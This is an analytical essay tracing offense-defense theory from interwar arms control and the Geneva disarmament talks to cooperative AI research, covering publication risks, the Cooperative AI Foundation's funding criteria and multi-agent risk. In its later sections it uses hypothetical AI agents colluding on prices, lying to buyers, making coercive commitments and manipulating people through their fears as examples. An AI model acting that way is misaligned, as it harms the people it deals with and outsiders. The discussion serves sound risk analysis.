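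### Tanks and doctrine

Self-interest explains much of what the experts said at Geneva, but disinterested experts would have struggled too, partly because a weapon's effect depends on how armies use it. British tanks first fought in 1916, supporting infantry who had to cross trenches and barbed wire, and did not quickly end the deadlock on the Western Front. In May 1940, German tanks led the attack through the Ardennes that defeated France.

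Tanks had improved between the wars, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of doctrine. A comparison within 1940 does so better, because France also had plenty of tanks. The strategist Bernard Brodie, whom Jervis quotes, argued that a properly concentrated armored reserve would have been the French army's best means of cutting off the German advance and turning it into a disaster.

In *The State of Knowledge on the Determinants of Offensiveness and Defensiveness*, Biddle (1989) surveyed military writing for the traits that make ground forces better at attacking or defending. He found little theory precise enough to test, but three ideas recurred. Some writers focus on the proportion of offensive weapon types in an army. Others focus on numbers, and think that attackers benefit from outnumbering the enemy and suffer when troops are packed densely into the available space. Still others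 focus on how armies use their troops and weapons. They think a defender who spreads forces in depth and counterattacks is hard to beat, while a shallow, passive defense gives the attacker major opportunities.

The Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz explained why depth might matter so much. In Biddle's summary, an advancing army has to garrison the provinces it takes, guard longer supply lines and detach troops for sieges, and it loses men to battle and disease. A defender who withdraws on purpose often collects reinforcements. In an invented example, an attacker starts with 120 units and loses 10 for every 50 miles it advances, while the defender starts with 80 and gains 5 over the same distance. After 150 miles, the attacker has 90 units against the defender's 95, and it has not had time to prepare positions of its own. Two defenders with identical weapons could therefore have opposite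 prospects if one made its stand at the border and the other farther back.

Biddle offers such ideas as starting points for a theory rather than as findings, and the classic writers did not agree on them. Clausewitz's contemporary Antoine-Henri Jomini thought that attacking was almost always an advantage in a single operation. If Clausewitz is right, technology alone does not determine the offense-defense balance. Lynn-Jones (2001) points out in *Does Offense-Defense Theory Have a Future?* that military skill and the way forces are used vary from state to state. A definition that relies on them can therefore describe the balance only between two particular states.

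### Defenses that help attackers

Anti-aircraft missiles can support an attack, even though they look purely defensive because they have to wait for enemy aircraft to come to them. Jervis argues that Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without air defenses that covered the battlefield. The missiles protected the soldiers who took ground, just as a bulletproof vest can protect a criminal.

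Protection matters most where fear of retaliation prevents an attack. Suppose a government would gain 30 by attacking but lose 100 when its victim retaliated, so it has no reason to attack. If it builds a shield that stops 80 percent of the damage, it would lose only 20, and attacking would bring a net gain of 10.

Some arms controllers applied this reasoning to missile defense during the Cold War. According to Jervis, they opposed systems that would protect cities but favored systems that would protect missile fields. A state with well-protected cities might be able to strike first and survive the reply, whereas protecting its missiles would only assure it that it could retaliate. The same interceptor could therefore make war more or less likely, depending on what it was protecting.

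### The enemy's weapons and the ground

Jervis also points out that France would not have needed tanks if Germany had not acquired them, whereas Germany would have needed them even if France had none, because they offered the only chance of breaking through the French lines. That asymmetry is a reason to call the tank an offensive weapon. But a peaceful state may also own tanks solely because its neighbor bought them, so an observer who sees only the tanks can't tell whether their owner is peaceful.

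The committee on chemical weapons faced this problem with incendiary shells and bombs. It wanted to ban them but exempted projectiles designed to shoot down aircraft, because banning those would have given aircraft a considerable advantage. According to the League of Nations document, the committee added that the exemption might lapse if the conference stopped the military use of aircraft, so the status of these projectiles depended on a decision about a different weapon.

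Geography matters in the same way. In the naval agreements of 1922, Japan accepted a navy three-fifths the size of the American one, and the United States agreed not to fortify its Pacific islands. Japan's navy would then be strong enough to win only near home. An American fleet attacking Japan would have to cross the ocean without protected bases, while Japanese cruisers, destroyers and submarines wore it down. A Japanese diplomat described his country's principle as "a strength insufficient for attack and adequate for defense."

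No feature of a warship makes it adequate for defense but insufficient for attack. The Washington Naval Treaty relied instead on ship numbers, bases and the distance across the Pacific. When Japan and the United States met again in 1930, Japan wanted 70 percent of the American strength in heavy cruisers and the Americans insisted on 60. The ships would have been of the same type at either ratio, but Japan's spokesman said that the extra ten percent was what made an American attack possible.

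### From weapons to arsenals

Even correct labels for individual weapons would not show whether an army as a whole was offensive or defensive. Fortifications are about as defensive as anything a state can build. But according to Churchill's memoirs, the German Foreign Minister said in 1936 that Central European countries would feel very differently about their foreign policies once Germany had fortified its western border and they realized that France could not get in.

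Those countries might worry because fortifications can free troops for an attack elsewhere. Suppose a state has 30 divisions and needs 20 of them to guard its western border, which leaves 10 for an attack in the east. If fortifications allow 5 divisions to guard the west, the state can send 25 east. Its eastern neighbor then faces two and a half times as many troops, even though the state has added only fortifications.

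Counting the proportion of offensive weapons, an approach Biddle found in the literature, would wrongly show a reduced threat in this case. The new fortifications lower the offensive share of the arsenal but increase the threat to the eastern neighbor. The count treats each weapon's contribution as independent, but armies combine weapons because each one's contribution depends on the others.

Delegates at Geneva defended the weapons they wanted to keep by arguing that they could not attack without the support of other arms. French experts said this of tanks, and the British argued similarly about battleships. Both were right, but such a weapon may still be the one that an attacking force most needs.

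### What leaders believed in 1914

Another difficulty is that governments act on what they think weapons do, which can differ badly from what weapons actually do. The standard example is 1914, when European leaders misjudged the balance. Each side thought that by moving first it could advance far enough to disrupt the enemy's mobilization, and knew that the other side thought so too. Jervis argues that if they had understood what trenches and machine guns could do, they would have hurried to dig in instead of invading, though he allows that war might have broken out anyway.

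After the First World War, people made the opposite mistake and overestimated the defense. When Americans argued at the disarmament conference that tanks and mobile heavy artillery had restored the dominance of the offense, few delegates agreed, and Jervis suspects the Americans may not have believed it either. Three months into the Second World War, the French Prime Minister still thought that the Western Front was deadlocked and that whichever side attacked would suffer enormous casualties, but the Germans broke through the following May.

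More recent evidence does not always settle whether a weapon favors offense or defense. The first analysts of the 1973 war between Egypt, Syria and Israel concluded that new anti-tank and anti-aircraft missiles had restored the advantage of defense. The missiles cost about $20,000 each and could destroy tanks worth half a million dollars. Further studies cast doubt on this conclusion, and in 1978 Jervis thought no firm judgment was possible.

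Because beliefs about weapons can differ from the facts, a rating can fail in two ways. The rater may be wrong, as most experts were in 1914, or may be right but be ignored, in which case the rating will not predict what governments do. Lynn-Jones thinks states often exaggerate the strength of offense, and he hopes accurate assessments could correct them and make war less likely, though leaders would have to trust those assessments more than their memory of the last war.

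### How far historians agree

Unlike the delegates at Geneva, historians know how the wars turned out and have no fleet to protect. Jack Levy's 1984 survey is a rough test of whether these advantages lead them to agree. Levy compared published judgments by historians and military writers about whether offense or defense had the advantage in successive periods, and found that the writers often disagreed.

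A few dissenters can make a long period look uncertain even if most historians share one view, so their disagreement does not show how often any two historians would differ. But historians also read one another, so some of their agreement may come from repetition rather than independent judgment.

Levy's survey covers whole periods rather than individual weapons, and a single judgment about a period can hide exceptions. Jervis quotes the scholar Quincy Wright's view that heavy mobile artillery gave offense an advantage in the nineteenth century, but notes an important exception in the middle of that period, the American Civil War.

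Levy's survey also showed that writers had meant many different things by an offensive advantage, which probably explains some of their disagreement. Two historians who agreed about every battle in a century could still disagree about whether offense had the advantage if they defined it differently. Agreement might improve if everyone used the same definition, but Levy's survey doesn't show by how much.

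### Clear cases and comparisons

The Spanish statesman Salvador de Madariaga remarked that whether a weapon is offensive depends on which end of it you are looking at. The French Foreign Minister thought the only way to tell was to examine the owner's intentions. Simon replied to such skeptics, in a passage Jervis quotes, that even if no fine line could be drawn, practical people knew some weapons to be well on one side or the other.

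The boundary between offensive and defensive weapons is blurred, but some cases are clear, and Jervis describes several. He takes the essence of defense to be keeping the other side out, so a purely defensive weapon is one that can do this without being able to enter the enemy's land. Forts and fixed guns qualify because they can't move. Systems that warn of an attack also qualify. Russia built its railways to a wider gauge than its neighbors did, which would have complicated supply for any invader, and also for Russia if it invaded them. Lynn-Jones gives bridging equipment as an example of a clearly offensive technology, since it is mainly useful for getting attacking forces across rivers inside enemy territory.

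These cases are less helpful than they seem. Germany's fortifications freed troops to attack elsewhere, and bridging equipment threatens nobody unless an army has forces to send across. In 1932 the Germans claimed that French forts were offensive because forts along a frontier can shelter an attacking force. More importantly, Simon's clear cases did not include tanks, battleships and aircraft, the disputed weapons that the delegates most needed to classify.

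Jervis's claim about forts is stronger when he applies it to a state's whole military posture. He argues that a state with only fortifications, immovable artillery and enough soldiers to operate them would pose little threat. The German example does not refute this, because Germany also had a large mobile army. This version of the claim specifies the state's entire arsenal, which a label on the fort alone does not.

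Marion Boggs, who published a history of these negotiations in 1941, suggested judging a weapon that has both uses by whether it is more useful in attack or in defense, rather than trying to determine its absolute character, in a passage that Jervis quotes. Mobile heavy artillery helps attackers more, because attacking troops do not bring fortifications with them and defenders can usually manage with lighter guns. Short-range fighter aircraft can cover an attack, but they help defenders more because they can't reach deep into enemy territory.

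Jervis reports that most governments at the interwar conferences accepted that the heaviest tanks and mobile heavy artillery would be especially useful to an aggressor. But the land commission could not reach unanimity, and the states disagreed about how heavy a tank had to be to qualify.

Boggs's question is an improvement because it allows for a difference of degree, but it leaves out what the weapon is used against. Heavy guns are more useful in attack if the enemy has strong fortifications, and they lose that advantage against an army in the open.

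### Comparisons under stated conditions

Lynn-Jones accepts the critics' point that weapons are often difficult to classify but denies that offense-defense theory depends on classifying them. In one version of the theory, the balance is a cost ratio that reflects all the technology available at a given time. A change in price can alter that ratio even if the weapons stay the same. For example, if tanks help attackers more than defenders, a cheaper way of making the same tank shifts the balance toward offense.

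He also imagines a way to measure this ratio. Every year, the US Army would hold exercises at its training center at Fort Irwin in California. The defending commander would get a fixed sum to spend on troops and any existing conventional weapons at current prices, and could choose any tactics. The attacking commander would have the same freedom and a growing budget. They would repeat the exercise until the attacker won a fixed share of the time, such as 70 or 90 percent. The amount the attacker needed to spend would give that year's figure.

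Lynn-Jones concedes that the standard would be arbitrary. He compares it to official fuel-efficiency tests, which do not reproduce anyone's actual driving but let people compare cars. Similarly, a yearly figure from one desert would be little help in judging an invasion across mountains, but a change in the figure could show that technology had made attacking easier or harder in that desert. Because both commanders would choose their own forces, no one would have to decide in advance which weapons were offensive.

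This reply defends the theory better than it defends the policy the Geneva delegates wanted. Lynn-Jones notes that controlling offensive weapons may not be completely consistent with the theory. A single figure for all technology could show a government that attack was getting easier, but not which weapons to ban. A government choosing what to ban, like a funder choosing which AI skills to advance, needs to judge individual items. The reply also doesn't address Jervis's second variable, distinguishability, since states can't reassure one another with defensive forces that no one can recognize as defensive.

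However, we could extend the exercise to test one weapon at a time. The commanders would play it first without the weapon and then with the weapon available to both sides. Suppose they did this on two kinds of ground, with a defender who always had $10 million to spend, and got these invented results:

| Ground | Attacker must spend without the weapon | Attacker must spend with the weapon | Effect |
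|---|---|---|---|
| Open plain | $30 million | $24 million | Favors offense |
| Mountain passes | $50 million | $60 million | Favors defense |

Both results could be correct. The weapon might help an attacker on the plain break through before reserves arrive, and it might also let a few defenders block a mountain road. A commission forced to call the weapon either offensive or defensive would have to ignore one of the two rows. The results would also depend on the commanders' tactics, so a defender who adopted a shallower line might get different figures on the same ground.

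The record since 1932 is strong evidence against treating offensiveness as a fixed property of a weapon, like its weight. The British and French tried to define it by weight, and proposed 20, 25 and 70 tons. The record does not count in the same way against a claim that a weapon makes attack easier on certain ground, against certain enemy forces, when both sides fight in a certain way. Such a claim may be false, but others can test it, and people who disagree can check whether they had the same conditions in mind.

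Such a claim also holds only under certain conditions. An expert in 1932 might have found that tanks helped attackers on open ground but were of little use in wooded hills. A French general who relied on that finding in 1940 would still have had to ask whether German commanders planned to use their tanks the way the expert had assumed.

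## How the idea reached cooperative AI

Whether a weapon helps attackers depends on the ground, the enemy's forces and how both sides fight, so a claim that it does has to state those conditions. Once a claim includes its conditions, the same reasoning can apply beyond armies that take territory. During the 2010s, security writers applied the idea to cyberattacks. In 2020 two researchers extended it to scientific publications, and at about the same time a similar question appeared in work on cooperative AI. Citations document the earlier steps, but the link to cooperative AI is an inference.

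### From conquest to any kind of attack

The first writers on the offense-defense balance considered only attacks meant to defeat an enemy's army and take its land. By the late 2010s, writers on cybersecurity regularly discussed a "cyber offense-defense balance", although cyberattacks don't capture territory. Garfinkel and Dafoe adopted this looser usage. They suggest that it is sometimes better to speak of "an" offense-defense balance than "the" balance, because each balance holds for a particular objective, form of conflict and set of actors. They think most histories of "the" balance describe only how it changed for European states trying to capture territory.

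The actors can be a specific pair, such as England and France, or a typical pair within a larger system, such as nineteenth-century Europe. But a finding about one objective may be of little use for judging another; for example, a network that is hard to shut down may still be easy to spy on.

### Rating a piece of research

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, cite Jervis as well as Garfinkel and Dafoe for the concept and say they are extending it to "an item of knowledge". An item's balance is how much it benefits attackers relative to defenders in an existing context. A military balance describes a whole situation, while an item's balance describes what that item adds to one. Rating AI capabilities one at a time requires the second kind of concept.

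In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote plausible text, but held back the largest versions because people might use them to mass-produce fake reviews and fake news. OpenAI called its gradual release an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from computer security, where researchers who find a flaw in a program usually warn its maker before they tell the public. OpenAI's critics also borrowed from computer security. A team at the University of Washington built a model called Grover to generate fake news and published the code, reasoning that malicious actors could easily build their own model and that defenders needed to study the threat. This dispute prompted Shevlane and Dafoe to ask whether arguments that work for software flaws also work for AI research.

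Shevlane and Dafoe first consider what publication adds to an attacker's abilities. It adds little if the attacker would have discovered the knowledge anyway or heard about it from other attackers, or if the attacker can't understand the research or lacks the money and expertise to use it. Attackers gain most when they are capable enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of ability the "Goldilocks zone".

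Suppose 100 groups would like to misuse a new technique. Ten could work it out themselves, and 60 couldn't use it even after reading a paper about it, so the paper helps the remaining 30. If the researchers also release working code, perhaps only 20 groups still can't use the technique, and publication helps 70. The rating for the same technique therefore depends on what the researchers release.

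Defenders may also have found the knowledge without help, or may already know about the danger. For them, it also matters how many more people will work on a defense once they hear of the problem, whether an effective defense exists, and how hard it is to get everyone to adopt it. Some knowledge also transfers from one side to the other. For example, the design of a system that detects attacks can show attackers how to avoid detection.

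Shevlane and Dafoe exclude the popular argument that publication does no harm because another group will soon publish the same result. They advise researchers to ask what decision they would want the whole field to make.

### Flaws that are hard to patch

These factors explain why computer security favors openness. Programmers can often patch a flaw within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to users. Attackers also have a good chance of finding the flaw themselves, so keeping it secret adds little protection.

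Flaws in locks, by contrast, are hard to fix. In 2003 a researcher with a background in computer security published a way to work out a building's master key from a single ordinary key. Locksmiths called him irresponsible. The only complete remedy was to give up master keys, which are useful, and change the locks by hand in buildings all over the world.

Nuclear engineering is the extreme case. If scientists had published research on uranium enrichment in the 1960s, India and Pakistan would each have become better able to destroy the other's cities but not much better at protecting their own, since a centrifuge blueprint doesn't help anyone build a bunker. Shevlane and Dafoe call such knowledge "offense-biased", though they note that nuclear weapons can also deter attacks.

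They think AI misuse is often harder to defend against than a software flaw because it exploits ordinary social habits. Criminals had recently used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone, exploiting people's habit of recognizing one another by voice, which is too useful to abandon. Software that detects artificial speech might require someone to monitor calls, and would sometimes flag real people. Detection also becomes less effective when attackers can adapt to it. The Grover team found that if a detector first filtered out the articles it recognized, the remaining ones were harder to detect, unless the detector could train on many of them.

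Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research harms security on balance in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. They leave out the other benefits of open science, so this is not a general argument for secrecy. They also don't say how much weight each factor should get, so two people could accept the whole list of factors and still disagree about a particular paper. The list would at least help them find the source of their disagreement, such as whether a workable defense exists.

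### Three ways cooperative skill can do harm

Dafoe and colleagues discuss the possible harms of cooperative AI in the same chapter where they define coercion. One is that cooperation may hurt outsiders. For example, reputation systems and cryptocurrencies help criminals trade on hidden websites, and bidders at an auction can collude to pay less. Cooperation can also undermine useful competition, as when students share answers during an exam. Dafoe and colleagues cite arguments from the law and economics literature that pricing algorithms may make collusion more likely even if the firms never communicate.

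Developing cooperative skill can also produce coercive skill, because the two draw on many of the same abilities. Someone who knows how to design institutional rules that support cooperation may also know how to make people obey, or how to make an institution benefit a few.

A difficulty remains because cooperation often relies on coercion. Groups punish members who cheat, parents hold back a child about to run into the road, and many people think a state can't function without a monopoly on violence. Competition between groups has also been a major driver of cooperation within them. Exposing AI agents to such competition may therefore be a good way to teach them to cooperate, but they might also learn to coerce.

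Despite these harms, Dafoe and colleagues hypothesize that large and widely shared increases in cooperative skill tend to improve welfare overall. They expect the direct benefits to the cooperators to outweigh the indirect harm to outsiders in many cases, and gains in coercive skill to largely cancel out. They also cite the historical growth from tribes to cities, larger states and a global economy. This evidence is weaker than it looks because, by their own account, competition between groups plausibly drove the growth, and a full calculation of welfare would have to include the groups that lost.

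The hypothesis is about broad increases in skill, but a developer or funder often has to decide about one skill at a time. Dafoe and colleagues ask whether we can identify capabilities that are "disproportionately useful for (pareto-improving) cooperation, as opposed to coercion". A change is Pareto-improving if it makes someone better off and nobody worse off. They suggest a few candidates, such as legal contracts that all parties must accept, but leave the question open.

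The question contrasts cooperation with coercion, so it does not clearly cover harm to outsiders. A skill that helped a cartel stay together without threatening anyone would seem to qualify as cooperative, unless the cartel's customers are among the people who must not end up worse off.

### How the papers are connected

Both this question and the one about weapons are about which of two uses something helps more. The wording is similar too. Shevlane and Dafoe describe knowledge as "offense-biased", and Dafoe and colleagues describe skill at cheap talk, meaning messages that cost nothing to send, as plausibly "cooperation-biased". Allan Dafoe is the only author shared by the military, publication and cooperative AI papers, and he wrote all three at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. The cooperative AI paper's acknowledgments list both Ben Garfinkel and Toby Shevlane.

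That is good circumstantial evidence that offense-defense theory influenced the question, but Dafoe and colleagues do not say so. They never name the theory in their discussion of downsides, and they cite neither Jervis's 1978 article nor the two earlier papers that Dafoe co-wrote. They do draw on international relations in other ways, for example by citing another work by Jervis, on signals that are impossible to fake.

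The dates do not settle the matter either. Dafoe and colleagues date their first draft to August 2019, the same month Garfinkel and Dafoe's article appeared online. Shevlane and Dafoe presented their paper the following February. Since the work overlapped, any of the three projects could have influenced the others, or Dafoe may have brought the same way of thinking to each.

If the question did not come from offense-defense theory, neither the theory's failures nor the support for it automatically apply to the question. Anyone who relies on the parallel has to argue for it, and the two questions differ in at least one important way. A defense succeeds to the extent that an attack fails, whereas cooperation and coercion can both succeed, because a state can keep a treaty with one neighbor while threatening another.

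### A criterion for choosing research

The Centre for the Governance of AI says, on its page about the paper by Dafoe and colleagues, that the paper inspired the work of the Cooperative AI Foundation. In March 2022 the foundation held an online seminar about which skills it should try to advance. The speakers were Jesse Clifton, a research analyst at the foundation, and Sammy Martin, a doctoral student. Clifton and Martin (2022), in *Differential Progress in Cooperative AI*, argued that the foundation should concentrate on skills that robustly improve social welfare, rather than "dangerously dual-use" ones.

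They called this goal "differential progress on cooperative intelligence". Like Dafoe and colleagues, they give understanding others and making commitments as examples of dual-use skills. Their abstract does not mention offense-defense theory. The foundation's course uses "differential progress" as another name for differential technology development, so the term is more clearly connected to the debate about the order in which technologies should arrive than to the debate about weapons.

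Clifton and Martin's criterion differs slightly from the question from 2020. Social welfare includes the welfare of outsiders, so a cartel's gains would have to be set against its customers' losses. A skill must also raise welfare "robustly", so a high average gain may not be enough. Suppose researchers test two skills in ten settings. A skill at making commitments raises welfare by 10 in nine settings and lowers it by 20 in the tenth, for an average gain of 7. A skill at translation raises welfare by 3 in every setting, so it is more robust despite its lower average.

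Clifton and Martin acknowledged that nobody can know whether the foundation is making differential progress without a rigorous way to define and measure it. They presented early-stage work on both problems.

The Cooperative AI Foundation, whose trustees include Dafoe and Clifton, has since made differential progress part of its stated mission, and its website refers readers to the seminar for details. The foundation also acknowledges on the site that defining the skills that make up cooperative intelligence will take further research.

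### What the foundation asks for now

In its call for research on capabilities, the Cooperative AI Foundation asks applicants to investigate how far differential development of beneficial capabilities is possible. It is especially likely to fund work on definitions and metrics that separate desirable capabilities, or desirable uses of them, from undesirable ones. It also invites work on how cooperation changes when some agents are more capable than others. It strongly prefers state-of-the-art methods for tests of actual systems, and points applicants to the methods researchers use to evaluate dangerous capabilities.

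The Cooperative AI Foundation's funding criterion thus depends on a distinction that it is still funding researchers to work out. In its course unit on back-fire risks, the foundation acknowledges that the question of what differential technology development would look like in cooperative AI "does not yet have a clear answer". One reason is that it is hard to recognize a safety technology before the danger it addresses has appeared.

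In the meantime, researchers have to judge each project as it comes up, and the course urges caution because they often can't undo a decision to publish. In one exercise, students review the papers from earlier units for research that might carry a risk. Shevlane and Dafoe's factors would make such judgments more systematic. A student could ask, for example, who could use a new method for making commitments, who would have invented it anyway, and whether the targets of a threat would have any defense.

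### Failures between agents

The foundation's technical report *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) begins with the ways groups of AI agents can fail. Miscoordination occurs when agents with the same goal fail to cooperate, and conflict occurs when agents with different goals fail to cooperate. Collusion occurs when agents cooperate where people want them to compete, such as in a market.

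This makes the setting an explicit part of the judgment. The same ability to predict what another agent will do could help two delivery robots stay out of each other's way or help two pricing programs keep prices high.

Hammond and colleagues also treat commitment as both useful and risky. Credible commitments may let agents achieve mutual gains they would otherwise miss, but agents may also use them for extortion or bind themselves by mistake. Hammond and colleagues list limiting agents' power to make commitments as one research direction, so funders could support research on restraining a cooperative capability as well as on advancing it.

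Hammond and colleagues also recommend testing systems together, because developers test them in isolation. The tests would cover cooperative capabilities as well as dangerous ones such as manipulation and collusion. A group of agents might develop a dangerous capability that none of its members has, and rating each member alone would not reveal it. However, they say that they almost entirely leave out the benefits of multi-agent systems. A rater can therefore use their catalog to decide which harms to look for, but not to judge whether a given skill does more good than harm.

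The Cooperative AI Foundation's newer funding also emphasizes risk. Its joint call with Google DeepMind and other funders, *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, cites a 2021 article by Dafoe and others on the opportunities that interacting agents create, and Hammond and colleagues on why making individual models safe is not enough. *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA*, the foundation's June 2026 announcement of the call, lists realistic and reproducible environments for testing agents, such as virtual marketplaces, as a priority. Researchers could use such environments to compare the good and bad effects of a skill if they measured both.

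### Whether the research speeds up dangerous skills

The obvious objection to this line of research is that it may hasten the harms it is meant to prevent. In *Cooperative AI*, a post for beginners, a member of the foundation's staff recalls having this worry. They had just finished a course on AI safety when they first read the list of cooperative capabilities, and they thought understanding, communication and commitment sounded dangerous.

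The author still thinks so, but replies that people outside cooperative AI are developing these capabilities anyway. The field's job is therefore to study the capabilities as they emerge and promote their beneficial uses, more than to advance each one. If the capabilities will be developed regardless, a researcher who stays away does not prevent this and leaves fewer people to study them.

This reply is a better defense of studying the skills than of building them, and the field has always intended to do both. Dafoe and colleagues list building agents with the capabilities needed for cooperation among the field's central goals. The two are also hard to separate. Dafoe and colleagues want environments in which cooperative skills can be both measured and learned, and a developer could use such an environment to train a skill as well as test it.

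Shevlane and Dafoe's advice about publication gives another reason for caution. They reject the excuse that someone else will publish the same result, and ask researchers to consider what the whole field should do. The advice applies only partly to cooperative AI, because researchers in that field can't decide what large AI companies build, but they can set standards for their own work.

The Cooperative AI Foundation already has one such standard, which is to give priority to projects that are unlikely to happen without its support. If companies are going to build persuasive and strategically skilled agents anyway, a grant that merely makes agents more persuasive would be a low priority, but a grant to find out who benefits when agents become more persuasive could be a high one.

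## What it would mean for a capability to favor cooperation

We need a measure of benefit to tell who benefits when AI agents become more persuasive. Offense-defense theory has several measures of who gains from a weapon, but they describe armies and land, so to use them we need an AI counterpart for each of their terms.

### Translating the terms

Garfinkel and Dafoe's terms for an attack can also describe one AI agent cheating another, for example when agents buy and sell used cars for their owners.

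| Military term | Counterpart in AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | An agent that uses the capability to gain at another's expense | A seller's agent that lies about a car's condition |
| Defender | The target, or the person it acts for | The buyer's agent and the buyer |
| Investment | The computing power, training, money and time that each side puts in | Composing a convincing story; checking repair records |
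| Success | What the predator gains and what the target loses | The seller's extra profit; the buyer's overpayment and repair bills |
| Territory | Whatever the parties can win or lose, such as money, private information or control over a decision | The buyer's money |

As in offense-defense theory, anyone who claims that an AI skill favors cooperation has to specify the kind of interaction and who takes part in it. Whether the skill favors cooperation may also change as the two sides invest more.

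The AI version needs two measures of success, one for what the attacker gains and one for what the victim loses. An army that captures a province gains about as much land as its enemy loses, but a thief may sell a stolen laptop for $100 when its files would cost the owner thousands to replace.

### Creating, taking and resisting

Nothing in the table corresponds to cooperation. A completely successful defender keeps what they already had, whereas two agents who cooperate can both gain. Defense therefore corresponds to resisting being cheated. Offense and defense are enough for military theory, but a theory of cooperative capabilities needs three roles: creating value with others, taking it from them, and resisting those who try to take it.

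Economists who study conflict use a similar division. Grossman and Kim (1995), in *Swords or Plowshares?*, model an economy in which people divide their resources among production, offensive weapons for seizing others' property, and fortifications for protecting their own. They pay particular attention to the case where nobody spends anything on offensive weapons and all property is secure.

Creating and taking also require different mathematical models. *Guns, Lawyers, and Markets* (Skaperdas and Vaidya, 2025) defines conflict as an interaction in which the parties' costly efforts work against one another. In its simplest contest, party A puts in effort a, party B puts in effort b, and A wins with probability a / (a + b), so doubling both efforts leaves A's chance of winning unchanged. In production, efforts work together. If two partners jointly produce √(ab), raising both efforts from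 10 to 20 raises their output from 10 to 20. A ratio of attackers' costs to defenders' costs describes the contest but not this gain in output.

One agent can play all three roles in a single conversation. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) reports 9,840 negotiations between language models, in which a buyer with private information about demand bargained with a seller over a quantity and a payment. Stronger models created more value. Before any deduction for slow bargaining, the top tier achieved 98.9 percent of the largest possible joint surplus, compared with 91.0 percent for the bottom tier. Stronger models were also better at resisting bad deals. The bottom tier accepted contracts that left one party with a loss in 19.2 percent of negotiations, while the top tier almost never did. When models from the same company bargained with each other, the stronger one also took more.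 Against the same seller, GPT-5.2 as the buyer took 37.9 percent of the surplus, and the weaker GPT-5-mini took 35.2 percent.

Taking a larger share of a bargain isn't predatory if both sides benefit and neither has lied to or threatened the other. But an agent that can judge how much the other side will concede can use that skill in honest bargaining or in extortion.

### People outside the bargain

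*The Social Costs of Monopoly and Regulation* (Posner, 1974) explains why customers lose more than firms gain when firms fix prices. Suppose several firms sell 100 units at $10 each, which just covers their costs, and then agree to charge $12 and sell only 80. The remaining customers pay the firms $160 more in total. The customers who stop buying lose about $20 if demand falls steadily as the price rises, and nobody receives that $20. Customers therefore lose $180 in total, which is $20 more than the firms gain.

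Rivalry can benefit outsiders, just as cooperation can harm them. Skaperdas and Vaidya point out that competing athletes entertain spectators, and that employees competing for a promotion may produce more for their employer. An assessment of a skill therefore has to include its effects on third parties, whether its users cooperate or compete.

### Which use gains more, and who can tell

For an AI skill, Jervis's two variables become whether it helps cooperation or predation more, and whether others can tell the two uses apart before harm is done. The skills below illustrate the four combinations. Their placement is a judgment about typical settings, and no one has measured it.

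| | **Others can tell the uses apart** | **Others can't tell the uses apart** |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperation gains more** | Writing contracts that take effect only if every party signs | Translating between languages |
| **Predation gains more** | Making public, irrevocable commitments without the other side's consent | Working out which fears make a particular person give in |

Anyone asked to sign a contract can read it and refuse. A contract to fix prices hurts people who were never asked to sign it, but a regulator who reads it can recognize it as price-fixing. Translation lets two honest traders make a deal they could not otherwise have discussed. A swindler with a good translator still has to deceive the victim, although a fraudulent offer in translation looks just like an honest one.

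The ability to make commitments without the other side's consent can support both promises and threats. It probably helps threats more, because people who want to trade often have other ways to build trust, such as paying in stages, while someone who would be worse off for carrying out a threat has fewer alternatives. If the commitment is public, though, anyone can see whether it supports a promise or a threat. Knowing what a person fears helps both a counselor and a manipulator, but a manipulator depends on it more. The person usually can't observe an AI system inferring what they fear, let alone what the system will use it for.

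If people can tell a skill's cooperative uses from its harmful ones, a rule may ban threats while allowing promises, so even a skill that favors predation might be tolerable. Such a rule is hard to enforce when the uses look alike, and the main options are then to accept some abuse or withhold the skill. A visible difference also helps well-meaning agents reassure others. An agent that can make only commitments that both sides sign can't issue a binding threat, much as a state with only fortresses can't invade.

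### A worked example

Even if we knew which use gained more from a skill, we would not know whether the skill did more good than harm. The following illustration uses invented numbers. Suppose that a skill adds 6 to the joint gain from each cooperative encounter. In each predatory encounter, it adds 12 to the victim's loss and 8 to the predator's gain. If a share p of all encounters are predatory, the skill's average effect per encounter is

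6(1 − p) + 8p − 12p.

This is zero when p is 60 percent. Below that share, the skill does more good than harm. A predator gains 8 from it in each encounter, while two cooperators gain only 6 between them, but the skill can still make the whole population better off because most encounters may be cooperative.

The calculation counts a swindler's profit as a benefit to society. *Should Offenders' Gains Be Counted?* (Miceli, 2021) recounts economists' decades-long argument about whether to do this. Gary Becker counted offenders' gains in his 1968 model of crime because he treated crime as another activity that harms others, like pollution. George Stigler objected that society does not seem to value what a murderer or an arsonist gains from the crime. David Friedman defended Becker's approach, arguing that economists who start by sorting people into deserving and undeserving have assumed their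 moral conclusions instead of deriving them.

If we ignore the predator's gain, the average effect becomes 6(1 − p) − 12p, which is zero when one third of encounters are predatory. Miceli quotes Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell as saying that, in the economics of crime, leaving out offenders' gains mainly means that society should deter more of the harmful conduct. For someone deciding whether to develop a skill, leaving out the predator's gains can reverse the answer. If half of all encounters are predatory, it changes the skill's average effect from beneficial to harmful.

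It also matters who has the skill. So far we have assumed that victims lack it. Suppose instead that they have it and can partly protect themselves, so their losses rise by only 6 instead of 12. If we still ignore the predator's gain, the good and the harm are equal when half of encounters are predatory.

| Assumptions | Effect of the skill on a predatory encounter | Share of predatory encounters at which the net effect is zero |
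|---|---|---|
| Everyone's gains count | 8 − 12 = −4 | 60% |
| The predator's gains don't count | −12 | 33% |
| The predator's gains don't count, and victims also have the skill | −6 | 50% |

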